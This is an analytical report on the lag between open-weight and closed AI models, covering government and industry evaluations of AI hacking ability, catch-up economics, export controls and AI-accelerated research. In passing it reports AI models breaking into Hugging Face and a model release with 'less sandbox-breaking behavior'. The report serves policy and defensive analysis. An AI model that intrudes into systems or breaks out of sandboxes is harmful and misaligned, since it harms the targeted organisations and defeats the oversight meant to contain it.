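The figure from private benchmarks could be too high. Testers who want to protect their questions often run Chinese models through outside hosting companies, and a faulty set-up there can lower the scores. OpenAI also had access to some problems in FrontierMath, one of the private benchmarks, and this may have helped its models pass thresholds early. But other recent results also show lags above four months. In September 2026, Epoch AI found a lag of about seven months on a test of reasoning about photographs of furniture assembly, and in October it found a lag of six to seven months on hacking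 tasks.

All these lags are measured from release, but laboratories also have their models before then. GPT-4 finished training 218 days before OpenAI released it. For Anthropic's Mythos model, Cloutier and colleagues assume that training ended in mid-February 2026, which would be 114 days before the release of Claude Fable 5. If a closed laboratory has a model for 114 days before releasing it, and an open-weight follower publishes its own as soon as training ends, a measured lag of six months is actually nearly ten months. The true correction is probably smaller, because open developers need time for testing too. A laboratory may also never release its strongest model, in which case the ECI omits it.

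A follower with the same benchmark score may still be less reliable on long tasks. Two models that get each step of a job right 98 and 95 per cent of the time would score three percentage points apart on a benchmark of short questions. On 20-step jobs that fail if any step goes wrong, the first model would finish 67 per cent and the second 36 per cent.

METR's time horizon comes closer to measuring this. METR estimated a time horizon of about an hour for Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking, released in November 2025, roughly level with Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released more than eight months earlier. The frontier had passed Kimi K2 Thinking's ECI score less than seven months before the model's release. Its time horizon for tasks it completes four times out of five was only about 15 minutes.

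People can also prefer a lower-scoring model for daily use. Within eleven weeks of Claude Fable 5's release, Moonshot's later Kimi K3 scored higher than Fable 5 on the composite that Cloutier and colleagues built. Cloutier and colleagues still preferred Fable 5 for their own work. They attributed this partly to the software Anthropic had built around the model, but largely to the difference between benchmarks and real work.

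### Whether the lag is shrinking

The UK AI Security Institute reported that the gap between open and closed models had narrowed over the two years to late 2025. But on the 17 benchmarks, the lag was shortest around January 2025, when DeepSeek released its R1 model, and then grew on both the public and private tests.

These findings are compatible if the lag fell steeply in 2024 and then rose somewhat. DeepSeek-V2 matched GPT-4 in May 2024, after a 14-month lag, so any comparison that starts before then will show a large drop in the lag. The increase since early 2025 is smaller and less certain. Kimi K3's score suggests that the lag on public benchmarks may have fallen again in the summer of 2026, but this is only one model's score, on benchmarks that the model's testers do not fully trust.

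## How long a lead in AI hacking ability lasts

In 2026, open-weight models trailed the best closed models in hacking ability by about four to seven months, close to their lag on general benchmarks. They came closest to the frontier on short exercises that test a single skill, and did much worse when they had to write a complete exploit or break into a whole network.

### The AI Security Institute's tests

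In July 2026 AISI published results from two kinds of test. One was a set of 70 short tasks in areas such as cryptography, finding flaws in software and reverse engineering (working out how a program functions without its source code). Eighteen need only a general technical background, while eight normally need ten or more years of experience in cybersecurity. Each model got five attempts at each task.

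GLM-5.2 matched OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex and Claude Opus 4.6 at all four levels of difficulty. Both closed models were about four months older, and Clark (2026), in *Import AI 465*, puts the gap to Opus 4.6 at 4.3 months. DeepSeek's V4-Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

The other test, "The Last Ones", is a 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network of about 20 computers. AISI estimates that it would take a human expert about 20 hours. Over ten runs, GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5, which was less than seven months older. It matched Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and was not among the best hacking models even when it was new. V4-Pro therefore lagged by more than seven months on this test.

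AISI treats the network results as weaker evidence because it has far fewer simulated networks than short tasks. It also can't tell whether a model stalls because it lacks the hacking skill for the next step or because it loses track of a long plan. This matters for forecasts because, if planning is the obstacle, an open-weight model could get past it through general improvements, without extra training in hacking.

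AISI measured a lag of six to ten months in internal tests of open-weight models released between January and September 2025. The lag in hacking has since shortened, but the lag on general benchmarks grew after January 2025.

The open-weight models were also cheaper. A full run on the network cost about $85 with either Opus model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro. On short tasks that Opus 4.5 and V4-Pro both always solved, Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task and V4-Pro $0.28. These figures use the developers' advertised prices, but AISI ran the open-weight models elsewhere, so real costs may differ. At those prices, an attacker could run V4-Pro on the network about 70 times for the price of one Opus run. Repeated runs help only with steps the model sometimes gets right, and on a real network every failed attempt could alert the defenders.

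### Other estimates of the lag

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) reached almost the same result for GLM-5.2. Its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) combines several cyber benchmarks into one score, and GLM-5.2 scored similarly to Opus 4.6. In overall ability, it was closer to GPT-5.2, from December 2025. GLM-5.2 was therefore about four months behind in hacking and six months behind overall.

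Lyptus Research measured AI hacking ability with time horizons, which METR uses for software work. A time horizon is the length of task a model can complete, measured by how long the task would take a human expert. Ten security professionals helped estimate those times for 291 hacking tasks. According to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*, frontier models' time horizon for hacking has doubled every 5.7 months since 2024. GPT-5.3-Codex reached 3.1 hours. According to a summary by 4o4-ai, GLM-5, an earlier Z.ai model, was 5.7 months behind the frontier. That lag equals the doubling time, so GLM-5 could handle tasks about half as long as those a frontier model on the trend line could handle.

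Lyptus also found that the budget matters a great deal. When GPT-5.3-Codex could use ten million tokens instead of two million, its time horizon rose from 3.1 hours to 10.5. At the usual rate of progress, that gain would take

5.7 × log₂(10.5 ÷ 3.1) = 10 months.

If an open-weight model gained as much from a larger token budget, an attacker could make up the whole lag by using more tokens. But GLM-5.2 stalled at step 11 even though AISI allowed up to 100 million tokens per run, which suggests that a larger budget is not always enough.

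In *Open-weight models trail closed models in cyber capabilities by 6–7 months*, Lee and Barry (2026) used a version of Epoch AI's index built only from cyber benchmarks. The highest-scoring open-weight model was GLM-5.3, which Z.ai announced in August 2026.

| Test | Open-weight model | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| 70 short tasks | GLM-5.2 | about 4 months |
| 70 short tasks | DeepSeek V4-Pro | 5 months |
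| 32-step network attack | GLM-5.2 | just under 7 months |
| 32-step network attack | DeepSeek V4-Pro | more than 7 months |
| US government's combined cyber score | GLM-5.2 | about 4 months |
| Hacking time horizon | GLM-5 | 5.7 months |
| Epoch AI's cyber index | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |

GLM-5.3's lag is longer than GLM-5.2's, more likely because the tests differ than because GLM-5.3 is worse at hacking. Most of the roughly 15 benchmarks in Epoch AI's cyber index measure exploit-building, whereas many of AISI's 70 tasks need a few years' experience or less. GLM-5.3 is unlikely to be worse at hacking because Z.ai made it by training the same base model further, according to noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026), and part of that training was practice on hacking tasks.

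### Why the type of task matters

The joint British and American test of Moonshot's Kimi K3 shows how much the choice of task affects the result. The main benchmark in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) was ExploitBench, which covers 41 known flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs web programs. A model earns partial credit for each stage it completes on the way to a full exploit. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports scores of 32.2 per cent for Kimi K3, 24.4 for GLM-5.2 and an average of 76.2 for the leading American models.

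Partial credit makes Kimi K3 look closer to the leading American models than it was. Those models reached the last stage, running any code the attacker chooses on the target, on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws. Kimi K3 reached it on none, so its true success rate is probably below 7 per cent.

On AISI's simulated network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the leading American models, and it completed the whole attack in one of its ten runs. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that GPT-5.5 became the second model to complete the attack in April, succeeding in two runs out of ten. The lag was about three months if it means the time until an open-weight model first completes the attack, but longer if the model must also match the reliability of the best closed models, which succeeded in six or seven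 runs out of ten. An attacker who can try repeatedly may not need that reliability, because a model that succeeds in one run out of ten has a 65 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in ten runs.

The security firm Irregular found a similar pattern using separate tests for short tasks, multi-stage attacks and open-ended searches for flaws in real software. Its *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports that GLM-5.2 did best on the short tasks and solved none of the multi-stage attacks. Kimi K3 did better on the multi-stage attacks, but *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* records no confirmed success on the open-ended searches. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports that GLM-5.3 later completed 3 of 13 multi-stage attacks at least once, the best result Irregular had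 seen from an open-weight model, though it still trailed the leaders.

The Decoder suggests that Kimi K3 may have learned much of its general skill from the answers of Anthropic's models. Anthropic's filters block advanced hacking requests, so those answers would contain little about exploits. This could explain Kimi K3's results, but it fits GLM-5.2 less well, because CAISI found that model closer to the frontier in hacking than in general ability.

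### Whether an open-weight model has matched Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and gave it only to selected organisations. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* describes it as a step up from earlier frontier models, with the largest improvement on multi-step attacks. On AISI's hardest short tasks, Mythos Preview succeeded 68.6 per cent of the time, GPT-5.5 71.4 per cent and GPT-5.4 52.4 per cent. AISI's figure of four to seven months for the lag between open-weight and closed models is based on open-weight models that had matched only closed models from before this jump. AISI therefore warned against using the figure to predict when open-weight models would match the newer closed models.

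According to jc-aiwiki's summary of Ho's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the earlier trend on Epoch AI's cyber index. If open-weight models keep following that trend four to seven months behind, they will match Mythos Preview 11 to 14 months after its announcement, between March and June 2027. This forecast is very uncertain, because the 90 per cent interval for Mythos Preview's lead over the trend runs from 3 to 13 months. Followers may also copy a large jump faster than the old trend implies.

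Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, repeats his earlier claim that GLM-5.3 had already crossed the Mythos threshold "by all measures". Z.ai's own results partly support this. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that GLM-5.3 scored 84.5 per cent on CyberGym, a benchmark for finding known flaws, ahead of both Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. But Mythos Preview had already come close to the maximum on CyberGym, so the benchmark no longer separates the best models well. Z.ai's own figures also put GLM-5.3 behind Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol on ExploitBench.

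Schneier (2026), in *The OpenAI Hack Shows the Genie Is Out of the Bottle*, argues that the model matters less than the software around it, which splits up the work and gives the model its tools. His example is Aisle, a Czech company that reproduced Mythos Preview's vulnerability discoveries with a smaller, cheaper model and better software. This is evidence that benchmarks run with simple software understate what a skilled team can do with an open-weight model. It is weaker evidence that such a model matches Mythos Preview, because finding a flaw is easier once someone has shown that it exists, and better software could improve Mythos Preview's results too.

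In November 2026, an open-weight DeepSeek model came close to a restricted American model, OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol Daybreak, in tests by the evaluation company Vals. Mediafax's *Modelele AI chinezești aproape gratuite rivalizează cu cele americane de top* reports that DeepSeek completed 73 per cent of the goals on two simulated company networks and the OpenAI model 81 per cent. On the harder network, DeepSeek completed 21 of 31 goals and the OpenAI model 27. An attempt cost $2 to $3 with DeepSeek and $17 to $46 with the OpenAI model. Vals did not compare DeepSeek with Mythos Preview, so the result shows only that the gap can be small on such networks.

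Epoch AI's lag of six to seven months does not establish whether GLM-5.3 matches closed models from before or after Mythos Preview appeared, because it is unclear which date the lag is counted back from. Counting back from GLM-5.3's release in August puts the model level with the closed models of January and February, before Mythos Preview. But Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, count back from late October, which gives a date between late March and late April, either just before or just after Mythos Preview appeared.

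As of early December 2026, no published evaluation appears to show an open-weight model equal to Mythos Preview across hacking tasks. Kimi K3 was clearly below it on exploit development, since Mythos Preview scored 57.2 per cent on ExploitBench in CAISI's earlier test. GLM-5.3 may be close on some tasks. Newer open-weight models exist, and *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) puts Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind the frontier, but that figure is for general ability. If no open-weight model has caught up, Mythos Preview's lead has already lasted nearly eight months, longer than most of the lags in the table.

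### Preparation time for defenders

AISI regards the lag as preparation time. Defenders who can use the best closed models have time to find and repair flaws before an equivalent open-weight model can reveal them. Once that model appears, attackers can run it without safeguards.

Some companies have used this time to find and disclose more flaws. Mediafax describes a paper that compares 13 large American firms given Mythos Preview with 267 Chinese technology firms that could not get it. The 13 disclosed about 36 more flaws per firm each month, on a base of 29, and the number found by their own security teams rose from about 4 a month to 32. Anthropic chose the 13 firms, which may explain part of the difference. The increase shrinks from about 120 per cent to 40 per cent when the 13 are compared with 26 large firms outside China.

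The paper counts disclosed flaws, but users are safer only once they have installed the patches. Attackers can exploit the delay before installation, as Epoch AI's Firefox experiment showed, so defenders need to both write and install patches before an open-weight model catches up.

One round of repairs may not be enough either. Mozilla has searched Firefox with one Claude model after another during 2026. A Mozilla engineer said in Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) that each round left fewer and subtler bugs, yet Claude Mythos 5.2 roughly doubled the previous version's discovery results. Fixing everything one model can find prepares a defender for open-weight models of that level, but not for those of the next level.

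AISI estimates that the frontier's time horizon for hacking was doubling roughly every four to five months even before Mythos Preview. At that rate, when an open-weight model matches a closed one after six months, the newest closed models can already handle tasks more than twice as long.

In December 2026, AISI reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra took over a simulated network much better protected than The Last Ones in every completed run. GPT-5.6 Sol had failed every time. A typical successful run with GPT-6.2 Astra cost $168, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). The network had no human defenders, and a configuration error gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended. Even so, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre told organisations to revisit their risk assessments. If open-weight models trail GPT-6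 Astra's September release by the usual four to seven months, one would be able to take over the same network between January and April 2027.

Open-weight developers can themselves give defenders some time to prepare, though Z.ai gave only two weeks, during which it held back GLM-5.3's weights while selected security partners used the model. About a month after the weights came out, Lambert argued that little had changed. He became less sure in late October, when a wave of serious vulnerability disclosures strained the people who respond to attacks. The wave could reflect defenders using the preparation time as much as attackers using open-weight models, because people who disclose flaws have often looked for them in order to fix them.

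### Who can build a capability and who can use it

Restricted release gives defenders access to a model while keeping its hacking abilities from most other people. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 and Claude Fable 5.2 are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Security organisations can apply to use Mythos, while Fable is open to anyone but blocks high-risk hacking requests and passes them to the older Claude Opus 4.8. OpenAI said in September 2026 that only a small group of testers would get GPT-6 Astra's full hacking abilities, and the public version refuses advanced hacking requests.

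As a result, two lags now matter. The first is how far open developers are behind in what they can build, which AISI and CAISI measured by testing closed models with their system-level safeguards switched off. The second is the gap between an open-weight model and what a closed model will do for an unvetted user, which matters to a criminal without access to Mythos. For that criminal, an open-weight model can be the best hacking tool available well before it matches Mythos.

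Saxe argues in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency* that attackers held back from using closed models because the provider could see what they were doing. Anyone with eight high-end processors can run GLM-5.2 without that risk. Saxe's title overstates the point if the danger is an attack that only the strongest models can carry out, but a somewhat weaker, unmonitored model may be more useful for ordinary crime.

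The restrictions can also stop defenders. When OpenAI's models broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, Hugging Face asked American frontier models for help with its investigation, but their safeguards blocked the requests. The company used GLM-5.2 instead, Axios reports.

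## Why AI leads shrink, and what could make them last

A follower can match a leading AI model with far less computing power than the leader used, because the amount needed to reach a given capability falls every year. In 2025 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computing power as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). Yet Zhipu, now called Z.ai, later built GLM-5.2, which matched closed models only four to seven months older.

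### How a follower catches up

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Developers keep finding better model designs, data and training methods, so each operation yields more capability. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's technical governance team, compares two Alibaba models. Qwen3-30B-A3B came out about seven and a half months after Qwen2.5-72B, did better on benchmarks and took about a tenth of the training compute.

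Such improvements rarely stay with whoever found them. Laboratories publish papers, researchers gossip and change jobs, and outsiders reconstruct methods from public information. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release, knowing only the outline of its design. The team's version scored about 80 per cent on a standard measure, compared with 90 per cent for the original.

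A release also shows rivals that something can be done, which makes them more willing to fund their own attempts. After OpenAI released o1, the first reasoning model, several laboratories built their own within months, some with several times less training compute. Followers can also train on a released model's outputs, and Epoch AI guesses that this shrinks a tenfold compute disadvantage severalfold but doesn't eliminate it. Followers still need to do their own large-scale training by trial and error, and models trained on another model's outputs may do better on benchmarks than in general use.

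A follower that understood a new method on the day of release might still need three months to train a model with it. If it caught up in four months, it would have had only one month to work out what the leader had done, so followers have probably begun similar work before the release.

The spread of ideas also helps leaders, who read the academic literature, study open-weight models and hire from poorer rivals. Junior research scientists at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about $350,000 a year, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. If both sides adopt the same improvement, the leader still has ten times the compute, and its next model will be better as well.

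### The catch-up formula

Suppose the leader trained its best model with R times as much compute as the follower can afford, and the compute needed for that level of capability falls by a factor of *g* each year. The follower can match the model after *t* years, when g^t = R. Solving for *t* gives

t = ln(R) / ln(g).

For a follower with a tenth of the leader's training compute, R is 10. If *g* is 6, the answer is 2.30 ÷ 1.79 = 1.29 years, or about 15 months.

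Researchers disagree widely about *g*. A 2024 paper by Ho and other researchers put it at about 3x a year, using models from 2012 to 2023 and counting only pre-training, the first stage of training. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites a 700-fold fall between 2019 and 2026 in the training needed to match GPT-2 at predicting text, which is a similar rate of about 2.5x a year. But both figures leave out the later training that teaches a model to reason or use tools.

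Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, included those gains by using the statistical method behind the ECI. They modelled capability as

C = k × ln(F) + b,

where F is training compute, *k* is the gain in capability from more compute, and *b* is the quality of the methods. They estimated *k* from three families of Meta's Llama models, because models within each family share a training recipe. Among frontier models, *b* rose by 0.297 a year. With *k* at 0.168, the compute needed for a fixed capability falls by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, each year. The three families gave very different values of *k*, so the plausible range runs from 1x to 50x.

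MIRI measured catch-up more directly. For each of several scores on Artificial Analysis's index, it fitted a line through the models that had reached the score with less training compute than any before them. The median rate at which the required compute fell was 16x a year, and an average weighted by the author's judgement was about 60x. Ho and colleagues had tried much the same approach in an appendix and got a median of about 10x, but they considered it unreliable because the results ranged from 2x to 400x.

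The last column of the table assumes that the follower's training compute grows fourfold a year, roughly the long-run rate for frontier models according to Globaia, a site that charts AI trends.

| Yearly efficiency gain | Basis | Months to match with a tenth of the compute | Months if the follower's compute also grows fourfold a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3x | Pre-training, 2012–2023 | 25 | 11 |
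| 6x | Ho and colleagues' main estimate | 15 | 9 |
| 16x | MIRI's median | 10 | 7 |
| 60x | MIRI's weighted average | 7 | 5 |

The higher rates probably describe a follower better than the lower ones, because MIRI measured how quickly others reached a level that somebody had already reached, whereas Ho and colleagues' main estimate concerns progress at the frontier. But MIRI's figures are probably somewhat too high. In the comments on the post, MIRI's author accepted that developers may have tuned later models more closely to the benchmarks. Later models also tend to use more compute when they answer, which a count of training compute leaves out. Dropping two models that critics considered unusually wasteful, Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, lowered the weighted average to 44x and left the median unchanged. The author's best guess was 20x, with an 80 per cent interval from 2x to 200x. At 20x, a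 follower with fixed compute would close a tenfold gap in about nine months, and the interval gives a range from five months to more than three years.

### What a four-month lag implies

The measured lag of about four months is shorter than any figure in the table. To catch up in four months with a fixed tenth of the leader's compute, a follower would need efficiency to improve by a factor of 10^(12/4), or 1,000, each year, which is far above any central estimate.

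Growth in the follower's own compute explains part of the difference. If that compute grows by a factor of *h* each year, the formula becomes

t = ln(R) / (ln(g) + ln(h)).

The four-month figure also counts statistical ties as matches. With the stricter six-month lag and compute growing fourfold a year, efficiency would have to improve about 25x a year, which is between MIRI's two figures.

The gap in training compute may also be smaller than tenfold for the models people compare. The tenfold figure covers a whole company's compute spending, most of which goes to experiments, and a follower can put a larger share of its budget into one training run. At 6x a year, with no growth in compute, a four-month lag would imply that the leader used only 1.8 times as much training compute as the follower.

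One well-known case fits the higher estimates of *g*. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek trained R1 with about a tenth of the compute OpenAI used for o1, though it calls its o1 figure speculative. An updated R1 matched o1 8.5 months after o1's preview. If the update took little extra compute, the efficiency gain was about 26x a year.

### Concentrated computing power and export controls

In the formula, a lead grows with the logarithm of the leader's compute advantage, so each doubling of that advantage adds the same delay, about 4.6 months at 6x a year and two months at 60x. Going from ten times the follower's compute to a hundred times would only double the lead.

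Compute also has benefits that the formula leaves out. Laboratories need it to test ideas before committing to a large training run, and some inventions, including the transformer design behind today's language models, save a larger share of compute in larger models. Epoch AI thinks this is partly why OpenAI and Google, which have plenty of compute, produced so many of the field's main advances. A shortage can push laboratories towards riskier ideas that save compute, as it did at DeepSeek, but Epoch AI doubts that laboratories with less compute innovate faster overall.

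Epoch AI guesses, with low confidence, that the overall compute gap between American and Chinese developers has changed little, and that this is why the capability gap has been fairly steady. This is consistent with the formula, in which the lag stays constant if R and the rate of improvement are constant.

The compute gap could now widen. American companies are building data centres that cost tens of billions of dollars each. American export controls limit the chips that Chinese developers can buy, and China's own chip industry is behind. Zhipu's chief executive, Tang Jie, has said that the gap between American and Chinese AI may be growing. Epoch AI considers it unlikely that the gap will narrow much over the next two or three years.

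Chinese developers can get around the controls, including by using smuggled chips and renting chips through cloud companies. Michael Kratsios, the American president's science adviser, alleged that Moonshot had access to Nvidia GB300 chips despite the controls, The Decoder reports. In the longer term, China could also make more advanced chips itself.

Leading AI laboratories may eventually find it harder to keep widening their lead in compute. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* points out that OpenAI and Anthropic have been able to expand their compute faster than the world's total supply grows because other users still hold most of it. If the top laboratories take a much larger share within a few years, their growth will depend more on how fast the world builds new capacity. Annual spending on new capacity is already approaching $1 trillion.

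### Models and methods that stay inside the company

A developer can slow its followers by not releasing its best model. Rivals then cannot study it, use it in their own research or learn from its launch what has become possible. By July 2026, Anthropic had a stronger unreleased model, called Model 2. On a test of how well a model could substitute for Anthropic's researchers, Model 2 scored 62.8 per cent and Claude Mythos 5 scored 50.3 per cent. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger Zvi suggests several reasons Anthropic may have held Model 2 back, including the danger of misuse and concern that it would speed up other developers.

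By November Anthropic had two more unreleased models. The Indian Express's *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that Model 3 finished training in August or September and Model 4 in September or October. The public indexes include none of the three.

A developer that withholds a model cannot sell it, and withholding it does not stop a rival from making the same discovery independently. Hiding methods can be more valuable than hiding models, because a follower that has the method can build its own model.

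The lag of open-weight models also depends on whether developers choose to publish their weights. Alibaba keeps its best models closed, and Meta has wavered over whether to publish its own. If the strongest followers stop publishing, the open-weight lag will grow even though no laboratory has slowed down. A government that measured its lead only against open-weight models could then overestimate that lead, because it would overlook its rivals' closed models.

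### When AI research widens a lead

AI models now write code, run experiments and analyse results for the people who build their successors. This help widens a lead if the leader's pace rises by more than the follower's. If everyone's pace rises equally, the follower reaches the leader's current level sooner.

Suppose, using the ECI figures, that a follower is 8 points behind and both sides gain 14 points a year. The table shows where the two sides would stand a year after AI speeds up research, for each of three kinds of speedup.

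| Change in yearly pace | Gap after a year | Time the follower then needs to match the leader's current model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8 points | 7 months |
| Both double to 28 points | 8 points | 3.4 months |
| Leader doubles, follower rises to 21 | 15 points | 8.6 months |
| Leader doubles, follower stays at 14 | 22 points | 19 months |

A leader therefore needs to keep most of the benefit to itself. If it sells its best model, rivals can use that model for their own research. If its new methods leak within a few months, rivals can use them even without access to the model. A leader with more compute still has an advantage in both cases, because it can run more copies of the model and test more of their ideas. Epoch AI expects this advantage to matter more over the next few years, and thinks it could widen the capability gap even if the compute gap stays fixed.

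A stronger claim is that AI research could keep accelerating without any extra staff or compute. Cunningham and colleagues call this self-sustaining acceleration. In their model, A is the efficiency of a developer's methods, and better methods affect the speed of further improvement in two ways. They change how hard the next improvement is to find, and they make the AI more capable, which helps it find improvements. Each effect has an elasticity, the percentage change in one quantity caused by a 1 per cent change in another. Progress accelerates by itself when

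(direct effect of A on new improvements) + (effect of A on capability × effect of capability on new improvements) > 1.

The direct effect is normally well below 1 because ideas become harder to find, so AI's contribution to research has to make up the difference. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that each extra ECI point would have to raise research productivity by at least 15 per cent to do this. They roughly estimate that the actual gain since coding agents appeared has been 9 per cent per point, though it seems to be rising.

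A leader can widen its lead well before it reaches that threshold. At 9 per cent per point, an 8-point advantage would make its researchers about twice as productive as a follower's (1.09^8 ≈ 2), if the follower could use only its own weaker model. The pace of progress might not double, because research also needs experiments, data and human judgement, any of which can slow it down.

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* argues that better software could drive very fast progress without more chips. If so, a leader could move far ahead using the data centres it already has. But progress might stall before the leader gets that far. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* includes Phil Trammell's argument that even millions of automated researchers would be limited by how well they could divide up work and recombine the results.

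### Whether research at the leading laboratories is already accelerating

Anthropic publishes an index of how much of its AI research and development Claude performs. It divided the work into 378 kinds of task and rated each one every month. Claude leads a task if it does most of the work from a general request and a person then approves the result. The share that Claude led rose from 1 per cent in March 2026 to 26 per cent in August, according to Globaia. None of the work was fully automated. Anthropic used Claude to rate the tasks, and its ratings matched those of staff exactly 59 per cent of the time and were within one level 97 per cent of the time.

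The index measures who does the work rather than how fast it goes. In September Anthropic had not found a sustained doubling of its pace. Its system card for Claude Opus 5.5 estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times, as Zvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement.)

METR published a higher estimate on 5 November, after eleven weeks with access to Anthropic's internal data and staff. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR concluded Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR considered 1.3 times and 3 times plausible too. On Anthropic's version of the ECI, the yearly gain rose from about 15 points to 29. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the speed-up,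 and guessed that AI accounted for about 80 per cent of it.

Anthropic's staff estimated in informal polls that the company's newest model made them up to 12 times as productive. METR treated those answers as very weak evidence. In a review of an earlier Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) had also criticised the company's use of a staff survey, partly for its small sample and the way it framed the questions.

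Even if METR's estimate is right, it does not show that Anthropic's lead has doubled or will double, because METR studied one company and had no comparable data from followers. When METR added other laboratories' models to the benchmark trend, the acceleration fell from 1.9 times to 1.4 times. METR thinks the lower figure may be closer to the truth if Anthropic was behind the frontier in 2025, because some of its rapid improvement would then have been catching up. But 1.4 could be too low if other laboratories had tuned their earlier models more closely to the benchmarks.

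Other leaders are using AI heavily too. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in October 2026 that coding-agent use by OpenAI's researchers, valued at public prices, was doubling roughly every month. If OpenAI and Anthropic speed up together, neither gains much on the other, but both could pull away from a follower with less compute for agents.

The public index shows some sign of faster progress at the top. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 in November 2026, about 13 points above GPT-5.5 Pro's score in the spring. The earlier trend would have added about 8 points over those seven months. This is weak evidence because it rests on a single model and the two scores come from different versions of the index.

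It is also unclear whether Anthropic's acceleration will continue. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) shows that rapid progress can occur without self-amplification, and that self-amplification can begin before any acceleration is visible. Globaia reports that METR's data fit both a one-time jump and a loop in which each gain speeds up the next. With a one-time jump, progress in 2027 would equal about two years at the old pace. With a loop, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, expects the equivalent of four to five years. A lead growing that fast would also raise the stakes of cheating on an agreement.

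How long any such lead lasted would depend heavily on secrecy. Anthropic removed from the public report most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said that explaining the speed-up would risk "handing out a roadmap for others to go faster", according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). The AI Futures Project doubts that such information would stay secret. It thinks China could probably steal the training recipe for an AI that matched the best human researchers, and could then follow within a few months.

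## How losing an AI lead differs from losing an exploit

Secrecy protects both an AI lead and an exploit. When a laboratory hides its methods, followers have to work them out themselves, and an exploit keeps working while the software's maker doesn't know about the flaw. The two advantages are less alike in how they are lost.

| | Exploit | AI lead |
|---|---|---|
| What ends it | The software's maker repairs or rewrites the code | A rival builds or obtains an equal model |
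| What the owner keeps | Code that works only on machines nobody has updated | A model that works as well as before |
| Whether use speeds the loss | Yes, because each use can expose the flaw | Not if the owner uses the model privately, though release can help rivals |
| How lifetimes vary | A quarter last under 1.5 years and a quarter over 9.5 | Lags between China and America run from 4 to 14 months |
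| What replaces it | Another flaw of similar value | A better model than the last one |

### What ends each advantage and what remains

Smeets writes in *How Much Does a Cyber Weapon Cost?* that a cyberweapon can stop working suddenly when someone patches the flaw it uses, while conventional weapons lose effectiveness gradually. That is true for a single well-run target, but a cyberweapon can take years to stop working across all the machines that run the flawed program. *Options for Persistence of Cyberweapons* reports that about 600,000 websites were at risk when the Heartbleed flaw became public in April 2014, and that only half had installed the patch two months later. A search in January 2017 still found almost 200,000 vulnerable devices.

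The owner of an AI lead may not know whether it is over, because a laboratory can lose its lead in one skill and keep it in another. In May 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that China was six to 12 months behind America in the most dangerous cyber capabilities. Ten weeks later Moonshot released Kimi K3, which rivalled the best American models on important benchmarks. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) presents the release as a sign of how quickly a lead can shrink. But Kimi K3 did not complete a single full exploit in the British and American tests, so Amodei's estimate of the gap in cyber capabilities may still have been right.

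The larger difference is who has the capability afterwards. A patch closes the flaw to everyone, including any rival who had found it independently. When a follower matches a leading AI model, more people have the capability, and a company that was worried about the leader's users has to worry about the follower's too. The owner of an exploit can also take it away from a rival by reporting the flaw to the software's maker. A laboratory can't do this to a rival's model, because withdrawing its own has no effect on the rival's.

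A cyber unit whose exploit has expired still has its skills and many of its tools. Smeets describes how developers reuse code and apply the lessons of one weapon to the next. For example, researchers have linked Stuxnet to an earlier worm called Fanny and to several spying programs. In this respect the unit resembles an AI laboratory that loses first place, because both keep the people and methods they need to try again.

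### The case for treating them alike

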